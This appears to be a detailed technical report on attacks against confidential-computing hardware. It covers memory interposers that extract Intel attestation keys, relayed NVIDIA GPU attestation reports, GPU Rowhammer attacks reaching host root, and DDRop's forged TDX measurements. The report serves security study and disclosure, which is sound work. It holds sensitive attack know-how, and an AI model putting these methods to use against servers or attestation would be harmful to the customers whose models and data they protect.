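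If a 32-gigabyte memory module reports a capacity of 64 gigabytes, the processor uses one more address bit than the module has, and the module ignores the extra bit. Addresses 5 and 37 gigabytes from the start therefore lead to the same memory cells. AMD's ownership table may list the first address as belonging to a confidential VM, but it records the second as a different page. A hypervisor can use the second address to copy the VM's encrypted data and later put it back, and the VM will decrypt the old data without an error.

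CyberInsider reports that the researchers could also bypass SEV-SNP's attestation, so a customer would not notice changes to a VM. The equipment cost about $10. TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed, letting hackers infilitrate your devices* adds that the method works on DDR4 and DDR5, the last two generations of server memory. Some manufacturers leave the configuration chip unlocked, which may let an attacker rewrite it with software alone.

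AMD assigned the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for a public vulnerability, and released firmware that checks the memory configuration at startup. According to *Rogue Memory*, a summary of the research, Intel's TDX and Scalable SGX already checked for duplicate addresses at startup and kept extra information in memory about which addresses they protect.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

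A check at startup helps only if the memory behaves the same way afterwards. Members of the BadRAM team built an interposer for DDR4, a board that sits between a memory module and its slot. It passes every address through unchanged while the server starts, so the check finds nothing wrong. The attacker then flips a switch, and the board begins to redirect protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls. KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, puts the cost at less than 50 euros and says the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. The attacker also needs control of the host's software to use the redirected addresses.

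The Battering RAM attack worked against both Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP. According to Intel (2025), it gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and an attacker could use it to reach SGX's attestation keys. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says that such an attacker could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a confidential VM.

The $50 board would probably not have worked against TDX, because it can make the processor read old data but cannot also restore the matching check value in the error-correction bits. A more complicated interposer could in principle do both. The security company Fortanix separately told Intel about a possible attack using an interposer that can replay data.

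Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap at about the same time. Their interposer recorded the traffic on a DDR4 memory bus without altering it. Memory traffic is normally too fast for cheap recording equipment, so the team slowed it down. Keysight (2025), which makes such equipment, gives the reduced speed as 1,333 million transfers per second, less than half of what DDR4 servers commonly reach. The researchers built a dictionary of ciphertexts and used it to recover the key that signs SGX attestation reports. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the interposer at under $1,000, using second-hand electronics.

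Lee, Jung and colleagues had already recorded memory traffic in 2020, by watching the unencrypted address lines of a machine running SGX (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). They learned which addresses a program used and in what order, but not the data. Chuang and colleagues cite that work for an estimated equipment cost of about $170,000. At that price, such attacks looked like a problem only for targets of well-funded laboratories.

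WireTap and Battering RAM both exploit deterministic encryption, WireTap mainly to read secrets and Battering RAM mainly to change data (The Hacker News, 2025). Neither directly threatened most servers with protected GPUs, because Intel's TDX processors and AMD's newer server chips use DDR5 memory, which runs faster. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDR5's redesigned command bus also makes address redirection impractical.

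### TEE.fail takes a key from a fully patched Intel server

Most of the WireTap team, with one new colleague, extended the method to DDR5 and published TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. TEE.fail was the first attack to record encrypted traffic on server-grade DDR5. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser that its manufacturer had never intended for DDR5. As with WireTap, they had to slow the memory bus.

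The interposer could monitor only one memory channel. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with two channels each, to enable TDX or SGX, so most of the traffic bypassed the interposer. The researchers worked out how a fifth-generation Xeon processor distributes addresses among the modules, then changed the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on the monitored channel.

They also had to make the processor access memory at the right moment. Data in a cache does not cross the memory bus, so the researchers repeatedly emptied the caches to force it onto the bus. They used the operating system's control over the enclave's memory to pause the enclave at chosen points, so they knew which step of the program each recording showed.

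An attacker therefore needs physical access to a server and full control of its operating system. The machine's owner has both. An outside hacker would normally lack physical access, and a technician who visits the server room might not have full control of the operating system.

The researchers attacked Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, a program that holds a key unique to each processor. Intel certifies this key, and the enclave uses it to certify the attestation key with which the machine's Quoting Enclave signs reports. SGX and TDX both rely on this arrangement. When the Provisioning Certification Enclave signed something, the researchers matched the ciphertexts, recovered k and calculated the enclave's private key. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report.

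Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a machine that Intel rated "UpToDate", its best status. They say nobody had previously extracted one from a TDX system with that status. They could then use the key to sign forged reports on any processor.

De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the memory bus's lower speed makes tampering easier to notice, but an attacker has to slow a machine only while extracting its key. The attacker can do that in private, on a server bought for the purpose, and later use the key to sign reports for a machine running at full speed. A customer who measured that machine's memory speed would find nothing unusual.

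Intel's recovery procedure offers little help. A microcode update can give a processor new keys, but an attacker can extract those the same way. Intel told the researchers that microcode updates could not change the memory encryption engine. It could revoke the certificate of a processor whose key had leaked, but only after someone discovered the leak.

The tests covered Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists the fourth generation and the newer Xeon 6, so the problem extends to all of Intel's DDR5 server processors of the time that offered TDX.

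### BuilderNet and Secret Network

Chuang and colleagues tried the stolen key on BuilderNet, a service for the Ethereum blockchain. Block builders choose which transactions enter the blockchain and in what order. A dishonest builder who sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell at the higher price that follows, a practice called front-running. BuilderNet runs its block-building software inside TDX to reassure users that the machines' operators cannot do this. The service processes millions of dollars a month.

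With forged attestation, a malicious operator could obtain BuilderNet's configuration secrets and front-run its users without detection. The researchers showed how this would work but did not report that anyone had lost money. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that attackers had used TEE.fail in practice.

Secret Network, the blockchain that had lost its master key to ÆPIC Leak in 2022, still gave every participating machine the same key and was vulnerable again. Chuang and colleagues could have joined the network with a forged report, but they chose an attack that did not need Intel's certification key, to show that customers' programs would still leak even if Intel found a way to protect its own enclaves. They watched the memory traffic of a Secret Network enclave, extracted a private key specific to that machine and used it to obtain the master key.

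### How a genuine GPU report covers for an unprotected workload

For AI users, the most important result is an attack on NVIDIA's protected mode, in which the researchers used the attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. They tested this through dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running packaged programs in TDX virtual machines with few changes. Two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides a chat interface to a language model, passed attestation while running without any TEE protection.

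Combined with NVIDIA's attestation procedure, the deception works like this:

1. The attacker prepares an ordinary, unprotected machine and signs a false TDX report for it with a key derived from the Intel theft. The report lists the measurements of the software that the customer expects.
2. The customer's verifier supplies a random number for the GPU to include in its report. The attacker forwards this number to another computer, which has a real NVIDIA GPU in protected mode.
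3. That GPU signs a report with the random number and its correct firmware measurements. The attacker sends the report back as if it came from the unprotected machine.
4. The verifier checks both reports. The TDX report leads back to a real Intel certificate. The GPU's report is entirely accurate, except that it describes a GPU the customer is not using.
5. The customer sends a model or a prompt, and the attacker's machine processes it in the open.

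This is a relay attack, which passes off a genuine report from one machine as the report of another. It works because the GPU's report identifies the chip and its firmware but contains nothing a verifier could use to tell which confidential VM the GPU is serving.

NVIDIA's random number does not solve this problem. According to Nertney, the company's attestation service stores each number with a hash of the GPU's public key for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses the same pair. This catches resubmitted reports, but a borrowed report is new because the GPU signs it in answer to the customer's own request.

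A service that checks both the CPU and the GPU does not automatically prove that they are in the same machine either. According to Intel's documentation, the combined check in its Trust Authority service collects independent evidence for the TDX virtual machine and the GPU. Intel verifies the TDX report, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's result in its own signed verdict. The verdict can therefore be correct about each chip even if the two are in different buildings.

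Normally, the software in the confidential VM provides the missing connection, because a genuine program requests the report from the attached GPU. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can replace that program, and nothing in the GPU's report restores the connection.

The extracted attestation keys were Intel's, but SecurityWeek fairly describes them as a way to compromise NVIDIA's GPU Confidential Computing. The researchers did not break the GPU, read its memory or learn any NVIDIA key, so NVIDIA has no stolen key to revoke. The GPU that supplied the attestation report is working correctly. An attacker does not need to own the GPU, because renting one protected GPU from a cloud provider should be enough.

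### AMD's ciphertext hiding

AMD added ciphertext hiding to its Zen 5 server processors to keep the hypervisor from looking for repeats in a VM's encrypted memory. The feature does not change the encryption, so the same ciphertexts still travel to the memory modules.

Chuang and colleagues placed their interposer in a Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding enabled and watched a confidential VM create ECDSA signatures with OpenSSL. They recovered the private signing keys even though OpenSSL's code for creating these signatures is constant-time.

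These keys belonged to a program inside the VM, and the group did not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. On the published evidence, TEE.fail therefore damages attestation less on AMD than on Intel. It can still undermine a check that a customer has already made. In the procedure CENSUS used on Google Cloud, the attested VM creates a private key and the customer sends data to whoever holds it. If a VM signs with such a key using vulnerable code, the server's owner could extract the key and impersonate the VM. The researchers did not test this against a GPU service.

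### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD say they never promised protection against these attacks. Intel points to its 2021 paper, which explained that AES-XTS gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against someone with physical access. Intel did not assign a CVE number to WireTap or Battering RAM, and it did not change its position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because its technical paper on SEV-SNP lists physical attacks as out of scope.

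| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Method | Response from Intel and AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Makes a module report twice its size | AMD added a startup check that Intel already had |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects addresses after startup | Both call it out of scope; Intel suggests an integrity mode on newer processors |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Matches repeated ciphertexts | Intel calls it out of scope |
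| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Matches repeated ciphertexts | Both call it out of scope |

The companies documented these limits years before the attacks appeared, so they did not invent them as an excuse. But AMD has applied them somewhat inconsistently. It patched BadRAM, which usually involves handling a memory module, but declined to act on Battering RAM, which achieves much the same thing with a different device. This may be because software alone can sometimes carry out BadRAM, or because AMD could fix BadRAM with firmware and could not fix Battering RAM.

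The researchers object that the limits contradict the reason people buy the product. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues sum up the sales pitch as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider". Wilke (2025), who helped lead the BadRAM work, describes TEEs in a doctoral thesis as isolation that locks out even the infrastructure's operator, with memory encryption to prevent physical attacks. The operator owns the building and employs the people who install the memory modules, so a protection that fails against anyone with a screwdriver and $1,000 of equipment does not lock the operator out.

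Chuang and colleagues assign fault more carefully, noting that Intel and AMD designed server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator. Many customers then built services specifically to avoid trusting an operator. Blockchain projects went furthest, with some letting any machine join if its attestation report passes verification, regardless of its location or owner. The low cost of TEE.fail counters developers' frequent argument that physical attacks required a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.

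NVIDIA's position is harder to defend than Intel's or AMD's. Its white paper, which Nertney and Mandakolathur updated two months before TEE.fail, lists interposers on DDR memory among the attacks that the protected mode should withstand. The paper leaves that defence to the processor's vendor, but Intel and AMD both say that they do not provide it. Chuang and colleagues record Intel's and AMD's replies to TEE.fail but none from NVIDIA.

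In the same white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur explain the danger of deterministic encryption, in which the same message produces the same encrypted data each time. They write that this would be "unacceptable" on the PCIe link, because an attacker could learn about the system from the repeats. NVIDIA avoids it there by changing a number used in the encryption with every message. But the model weights and prompts on that link usually come from the host's memory, where the processor encrypts them deterministically.

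How much the dispute matters depends on who runs the server. At a large cloud provider, guards, cameras and the division of work between technicians and administrators make TEE.fail difficult for a dishonest employee to carry out, so the vendors' position is reasonable there. It does not help a customer who rents from an unknown operator, or an inspector who suspects the owner of the data centre, because for them the person with physical access is the adversary.

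### What customers can do in the meantime

Intel suggests turning on the cryptographic integrity mode available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. This mode gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which change what the processor reads. It does not prevent TEE.fail, because the interposer used in that attack only records traffic and leaves no error for an integrity check to find.

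Bringing back encryption that varies with every write would address the cause, but it requires a new memory encryption engine. According to *TEE Anchor*, it is unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for such hardware. The only Intel design with this protection was the PC version of SGX, which Intel has discontinued, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that can cover large memories without losing the older guarantees. They expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Within a year, another team had published DDRop, an attack that discards writes to DDR5 at full speed.

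Some services now check where a processor is. After the TEE.fail researchers warned them, several blockchain projects began to require evidence that a machine belonged to a known cloud provider. Others are introducing lists of individual processors known to be in secure places, and withhold secrets from the rest. Intel supports a similar approach, in which a data centre's owner states which processors' certificates belong to its machines.

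These checks would have stopped the forgeries in the TEE.fail tests, because the researchers' own processor would not have been on the list. They work only if no attacker has ever had physical access to a listed processor, since a key extracted before the processor reached the data centre would still work afterwards. The customer must also trust whoever runs the data centre and keeps the list.

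## Flipping bits in GPU memory, July 2025 to November 2026

The interposer attacks targeted the host processor's memory. In July 2025 researchers showed that a program running on a GPU could corrupt the graphics card's memory without any added hardware. By August 2026 an attack of this kind could take over the host computer even with the GPU's error correction on. All the successful attacks were on workstation and consumer cards, and nobody has shown one on an H100 or on any GPU in protected mode.

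### How hammering flips a bit

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a cell, the chip has to activate its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. Charge also leaks away by itself, so the chip refreshes every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory on many NVIDIA cards. A program that activates one row often enough between refreshes can make a cell in a neighbouring row lose its value, an effect called Rowhammer. The program never accesses the row it damages, so the usual checks on memory access do not stop it.

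The problem has grown as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which flipping a bit took about 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory but only 10,000 in DDR4. Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh, a circuit in the memory chip that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers evade it by also accessing decoy rows.

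Error-correcting code (ECC) is a second defence. The memory stores extra check bits with the data, apparently one byte for every 16 on NVIDIA's workstation cards. The hardware can correct one wrong bit in those 16 bytes, and can detect two but not correct them. Three wrong bits can look exactly like a single error somewhere else, so the hardware flips a fourth bit that was right and reports a successful correction. ECC takes up 6.25% of a GDDR6 card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, so many owners leave it off.

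### From eight flips to control of the host

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. University of Toronto researchers tested it on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as CPU memory, so a single thread could not activate rows fast enough. They used many threads at once and got close to the maximum rate the memory allows. They found eight bit flips across the four memory banks they tested.

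Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit model weight changes a value of 0.5 to 32,768. A single flip of this kind reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and ECC had to be off. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and advised customers to turn on ECC. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from Volta to Blackwell, including Hopper.

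In April 2026, three attacks used bit flips to take control of the GPU's page tables. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, which keeps programs out of each other's data. NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in GPU memory, where a bit flip can change the location an entry refers to. The attackers arranged the memory so that the altered entry pointed to another part of their own page table. They could then write entries themselves and reach any location in GPU memory. Each entry also specifies whether the address is on the GPU or in the host's memory, so the attackers could use the same method to access host memory.

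In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues increased the number of flips about 64-fold by hammering the rows on both sides of their target, in several banks at once. Of the 25 cards they tested, nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. Their attack let an ordinary user's GPU program read and write all of the host's memory. GeForge gained much the same access by corrupting the page directory, one level above the page table. It caused 1,171 flips on a consumer RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

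The IOMMU, the unit that limits which host memory a device may access, stops both attacks from reaching the rest of the host, but many Linux systems leave it off by default. It did not stop the third attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Even with the IOMMU on, a GPU can write to the host memory that its driver uses to exchange messages with it. The driver trusts these messages because only the GPU's own controller is supposed to write them. The researchers used their control of the GPU to write a message with a false length. The driver then copied too much data and overwrote some of its own pointers, which let the researchers change memory elsewhere in the Linux kernel. This gave them a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights. By reading the driver's code, they found dozens of places where it used values from the GPU without checking them.

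GPUBreach needed few bit flips. The researchers found 34 in six memory banks of an A6000, nine of them in usable positions, and finding each usable one took about three hours. Taking control of the GPU's memory then took 17 seconds on average. The researchers stole secret keys from another program on the same GPU. Each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond, and they caught it in only 4.4% of 1,000 attempts. They also copied the weights of a language model from a running server.

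NVIDIA told Lin and colleagues that it might update its Rowhammer notice. The existing advice to turn on ECC still worked, because none of the April attacks could get past ECC. The researchers also recommended that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU. This would block their route to the host but not protect other programs' data on the GPU.

### GPUThor defeats error correction

GPUThor, made public in August 2026, got past ECC by causing far more flips. Earlier GPU attacks accessed decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. Attackers on CPUs already concentrated on the rows next to the target, but this had not worked on GPUs. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that this was because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one activation when they come from threads in the same group. Requests from different groups for different parts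 of the row stay separate. They also found that Target Row Refresh acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals.

With these two findings they could activate the important rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer, up to 110,000 times between refreshes. The weakest cells on their cards flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations. They hammered four banks on each of four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, for 24 hours per bank. ECC was off in these tests, so the table shows the number of flips without correction.

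| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes | Also attacked with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | No |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | Yes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | No |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | No |

With ECC off, the group could take control of GPU memory on any of the four cards in about a minute. The same attack on the A6000 took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's hammering method.

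The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. In four of the A6000's memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. Both kinds of error let them take control of the host.

The missed error was three flipped bits. ECC treated them as a single-bit error and changed a fourth bit, and the GPU kept running with a corrupted page table. The researchers then followed the GPUBreach method and gained root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

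The attack could use the detected errors because NVIDIA's driver reacts slowly, so programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after ECC reports an error it cannot correct. During that time, they can still use the corrupted data. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions the attack could use. The attack needed less than a millisecond to change its own process's privileges in host memory, and it kept root access after the GPU crashed. It works only with the IOMMU off, because the GPUBreach method of bypassing it is hard to complete within 10 milliseconds.

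The researchers gained root access with ECC on, but only on the A6000. Their strongest result, with the IOMMU also on, depends on a single triple flip on that card. The A5000 is probably more exposed, since it had both of the triple flips found with ECC off, but the researchers could not test this. Two press reports do not match the paper. OffSeq's *GPUThor* (2026), a summary of an article by the security company Kaspersky, said that nobody had demonstrated arbitrary code execution. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported a root shell on all four cards with ECC on.

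The table below compares the five attacks on the A6000. The flip rates come from the GPUThor paper, whose figure for GDDRHammer is somewhat lower than the average Hu and colleagues reported.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Works with ECC on | Access to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | None shown |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | All memory, if the IOMMU is off |
| GeForge | 18 | No | Yes, if the IOMMU is off |
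| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Root, even with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Root, with the IOMMU on only after a triple flip |

An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task. With ECC on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour, and each crash required a reset. Assuming 18 minutes per recovery, Lin and colleagues calculated that a cloud server would lose about five and a half hours a day. After nine of these crash-causing errors in one memory bank, which took less than 18 hours of hammering, the card reported enough faults to qualify for a warranty replacement.

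Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. ECC is still worth turning on, because it raised the time to find usable flips on the A6000 from under a minute to about four days. During that time an administrator might notice a sudden rise in corrected errors. But the GPU's counter for these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and it records a triple flip that ECC missed as a successful correction. A lasting fix would need stronger error correction or memory chips that count how often each row is activated.

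### Would it work on an H100 in protected mode?

The H100 uses stacked memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6, and no published attack has flipped bits in HBM from a program running on a GPU. GPUThor reports that its method caused no flips in the gigabyte tested on an A30, an Ampere card with HBM2. It also reports none on newer Ada cards with GDDR6, or on two other Ampere models, the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080. Tom's Hardware reports that cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 also withstood the attacks published in April.

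These failures do not show that HBM is immune. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests with special equipment in which HBM2 chips needed about 20,000 activations to flip a bit, not many more than the GDDR6 on the vulnerable cards needed. The A30 may have a version of Target Row Refresh that GPUThor's access pattern does not bypass. Newer HBM3 chips have their own error correction, which the GPUThor paper argues would still be vulnerable to several flips at once. Nobody has tested that argument on an H100. NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC on Hopper and Blackwell is only weak evidence that they are vulnerable, since a vendor might recommend it as a precaution.

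None of the five attacks involved protected mode, which the Ampere workstation cards lack. The GPUBreach paper lists the attack's effect in protected mode as "Unknown", but notes that the memory feature the attack relies on is available in that mode.

If someone found a way to hammer an H100's memory, protected mode would still limit who could use the attack. The attacker has to run a program on the GPU, and protected mode prevents the server's owner from running one from outside the confidential VM. The most likely attacker would be a customer of a service that runs several customers' programs in one VM. That customer could probably read and change the others' models and data, because the H100 does not encrypt its HBM.

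Getting from the GPU into the VM's driver would be harder than in GPUBreach. Protected mode encrypts messages to the driver, so an attacker would need the key to forge one, and the GPU cannot access the VM's private memory. An attacker who took over the host instead would gain little against the VM, because it is already designed for a hostile host.

Rowhammer would not let an attacker forge a GPU's attestation report either, unless it also exposed the signing key, which none of these attacks did. But it could change what the GPU does after the customer has checked the report. GPUBreach changed one instruction in NVIDIA's standard mathematics library while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, and their running time changed by less than 7%. A new attestation report would still match the reference values, because it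 does not cover the programs in GPU memory.

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell is unusual in having both GDDR memory and a protected mode, and it encrypts that memory. If NVIDIA encrypts it in blocks, as Intel and AMD do with server memory, one flipped bit would scramble a whole block when the GPU decrypts it. An attacker could still crash programs that way, but would find it much harder to point a page-table entry at a chosen location.

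### Timing channels between customers

Two papers from late 2026 describe attacks that change no data but reveal what another customer is doing. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies the GH200, which combines an Arm processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can use the processor's memory directly, and hardware counters record how often it accesses each region. After 256 accesses to a region, the driver moves the data into GPU memory, where the GPU can reach it faster.

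Multi-Instance GPU is supposed to isolate customers from one another, but they share the same counters. A customer who accesses enough pages can push out another's counters and delay the movement of that customer's data. Two cooperating programs could use this to exchange about 8,500 bits per second across the partition. Customers also share the driver, and the time it takes to move data depends on what else the driver is doing. The researchers could use these delays to identify a neighbour's language model with roughly 90% accuracy, and to estimate the number of tokens it processed to within about five on average.

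NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not require shared NVLink. They ran their tests in containers, which separate customers' software but share one driver, so they did not test protected mode. The leak through a shared driver would not arise between two confidential VMs that each have their own GPU, because each VM runs its own driver.

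The second attack works between customers on separate GPUs. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it on RTX 6000 Ada and Blackwell workstation cards in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. One GPU repeatedly timed reads from its own area of host memory. Those reads slowed down when the other GPU wrote to many different pages of host memory, because the IOMMU must look up each page's location and its lookups compete with the attacker's reads for the same memory controller. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on, so the IOMMU causes this leak even though it blocks GDDRHammer.

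The delays showed how long a language model spent generating each answer. From this the attacker could estimate the answer's length, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual lengths. With some models the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, because refusals were shorter than ordinary answers. Balanced accuracy for this was up to 95.5%. The attack failed on about a third of new victim processes, and it needs a model that continuously writes data to host memory. A production setup that moved data in short bursts did not leak enough to exploit.

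Song and colleagues tested separation between processes, containers and user accounts, but not between confidential VMs. Encryption would not remove the signal, because moving encrypted data also takes time. But the signal depends on how many different pages the victim uses, and in protected mode the data passes through a staging buffer. If the driver keeps reusing the same small part of that buffer, the signal might be too weak to use. A cloud provider can avoid this uncertainty by placing customers on separate memory controllers, which almost eliminated the signal in the tests.

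## Dropped memory writes and relayed attestations, 2026

The GPU memory attacks did not change the contents of attestation reports, but two results from 2026 undermined attestation itself without requiring a stolen attestation key. DDRop, a physical attack on the host processor's memory, made Intel's TDX produce a valid report with a false measurement. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that a client can check a genuine report and still send its data to a different machine.

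### An old value that still decrypts

Server TEEs lack freshness, so the processor cannot detect whether memory has returned the latest value or an older one. Suppose a confidential VM keeps a list of people who may fetch the key to a model's weights. One employee's entry is 1, which the processor has stored encrypted as 7B 20 … (the ciphertexts here are invented). When the employee leaves, the VM changes the entry to 0, and the processor sends a new ciphertext, E4 91 …, to the same address. If the memory module drops that write, it still holds 7B 20 …. The processor later decrypts this with the same memory encryption key and address and gets a valid 1, so the former employee can still fetch the key to the weights. TDX's 28-bit check value does not expose the dropped write, because the old check value also remains in memory and still matches the old data.

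DDRop makes writes disappear in this way. De Meulemeester and colleagues, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, published it in September 2026. Their interposer sits between the processor and a DDR5 memory module. It causes a parity error in a write command, so the module discards the command as damaged. The interposer also blocks the signal that would report the error to the processor, which carries on as if the write had succeeded.

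The parts for one interposer cost $159 in a production run of ten, excluding design and assembly. The attacker must control the server's hypervisor and BIOS and needs a few minutes of physical access, once, to install the board. The rest of the attack happens in software. A technician could install the board, or someone could fit it while the server is in transit.

Unlike the TEE.fail interposer, DDRop changes what the memory holds and runs at full memory speed. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

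### From a missing write to a false report

TDX has a separate page table for each confidential VM. The TDX module manages these tables so that a hostile hypervisor cannot connect one VM to another's memory. DDRop gets around this as follows:

1. The attacker starts a confidential VM of their own and leaves chosen data, encrypted with that VM's key, in a part of memory.
2. The hypervisor gives that memory to the TDX module for a new page of the VM's page table.
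3. The TDX module writes empty entries over the old contents, but the interposer makes the memory module discard those writes.
4. The old data remains. TDX encrypts a VM's page table with the VM's own key, so the data decrypts into valid entries of the attacker's choosing.

The attacker's VM can now map its memory onto any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this method works every time, and they used it in two attacks.

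The first attack reads the memory of another customer's VM. TDX keeps a control structure for each VM, which records whether the hypervisor may debug it. The attacker's VM overwrites part of the victim's control structure, but it can only write data encrypted with its own key. That data decrypts to noise under the victim's key, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on, as with Fabricked on AMD. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory in plaintext through the debugging interface and restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.

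In the second attack, the attacker changes the control structure of their own VM, which can run any software they like. The key is the right one this time, so the attacker can write exact values instead of noise. They replace the VM's launch measurement with that of the software the customer expects. When the VM requests a report, the TDX module returns a valid report containing the false measurement.

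TDX has two integrity modes. Logical integrity is the default, and cryptographic integrity, the stronger mode, uses the 28-bit check value.

| Result on TDX | Default mode | Stronger mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another customer's VM | Works | Not shown; the mode blocks tampering with data under another VM's key |
| False measurement for the attacker's own VM | Works | Works |

Intel had suggested the stronger mode as extra protection after Battering RAM. It protects customers whose VMs are already running on a server from DDRop, but not new customers, who may accept a false report and send their data to the attacker's VM.

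A false report made with DDRop has to come from a server that contains the interposer, whereas in TEE.fail a stolen Intel key could sign reports for any number of machines. But with DDRop, Intel has no stolen key to revoke, and the report comes from a fully patched processor.

The published demonstrations concern the processor. On a server with a protected GPU, the attacker should be able to attach that GPU to the falsely measured VM, and so would not need to borrow a GPU report from another computer, as the attackers in TEE.fail did.

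### A smaller result on AMD

DDRop also makes confidential VMs on AMD's SEV-SNP use old data, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestation only for Intel. AMD could fix *CacheWarp* with microcode because that attack dropped writes inside the processor, whereas DDRop drops them after they leave it. To get a false attestation report on an AMD server, an attacker could instead use Mior, which XCA classes as software-only.

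Intel and AMD learned of DDRop before publication. They had already ruled interposers out of scope when responding to Battering RAM and TEE.fail. DDRop was nevertheless foreseeable. After Battering RAM, its researchers told SecurityWeek that a more advanced interposer might work on DDR5 because the companies had not fixed the underlying problem.

A firmware change might block part of the attack. For example, the TDX module could read new page-table entries back from memory before using them, but the attacker could then look for other writes to discard. Restoring freshness for all of memory requires new processors.

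### How a client checks one machine and talks to another

An attacker can also deceive a client with an accurate attestation report if the client is wrong about which machine it is connected to. TLS, the protocol that secures websites, encrypts a connection and normally uses a certificate to establish the server's identity, but it provides no evidence of what software the server runs. Attested TLS adds that evidence by tying an attestation report to the connection.

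Intel published a version of attested TLS called RA-TLS. Its paper, *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), warned of relay attacks. In 2026, Sardar's group found that attested TLS was still vulnerable to them, and also to a different kind of attack they call diversion.

In a diversion attack, the client is connected to a genuine TEE on the wrong machine. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that attested TLS protocols do not verify the server's identity. RA-TLS, for example, sends the attestation report in place of the usual certificate. When a client tries to connect to a well-guarded data centre, an attacker who can redirect network traffic can send the connection to a machine elsewhere that runs the same approved software in a TEE. The report is genuine and the measurements match, so the client accepts the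 machine. Sardar (2025) notes that an attacker could also divert a connection to another machine within the same data centre.

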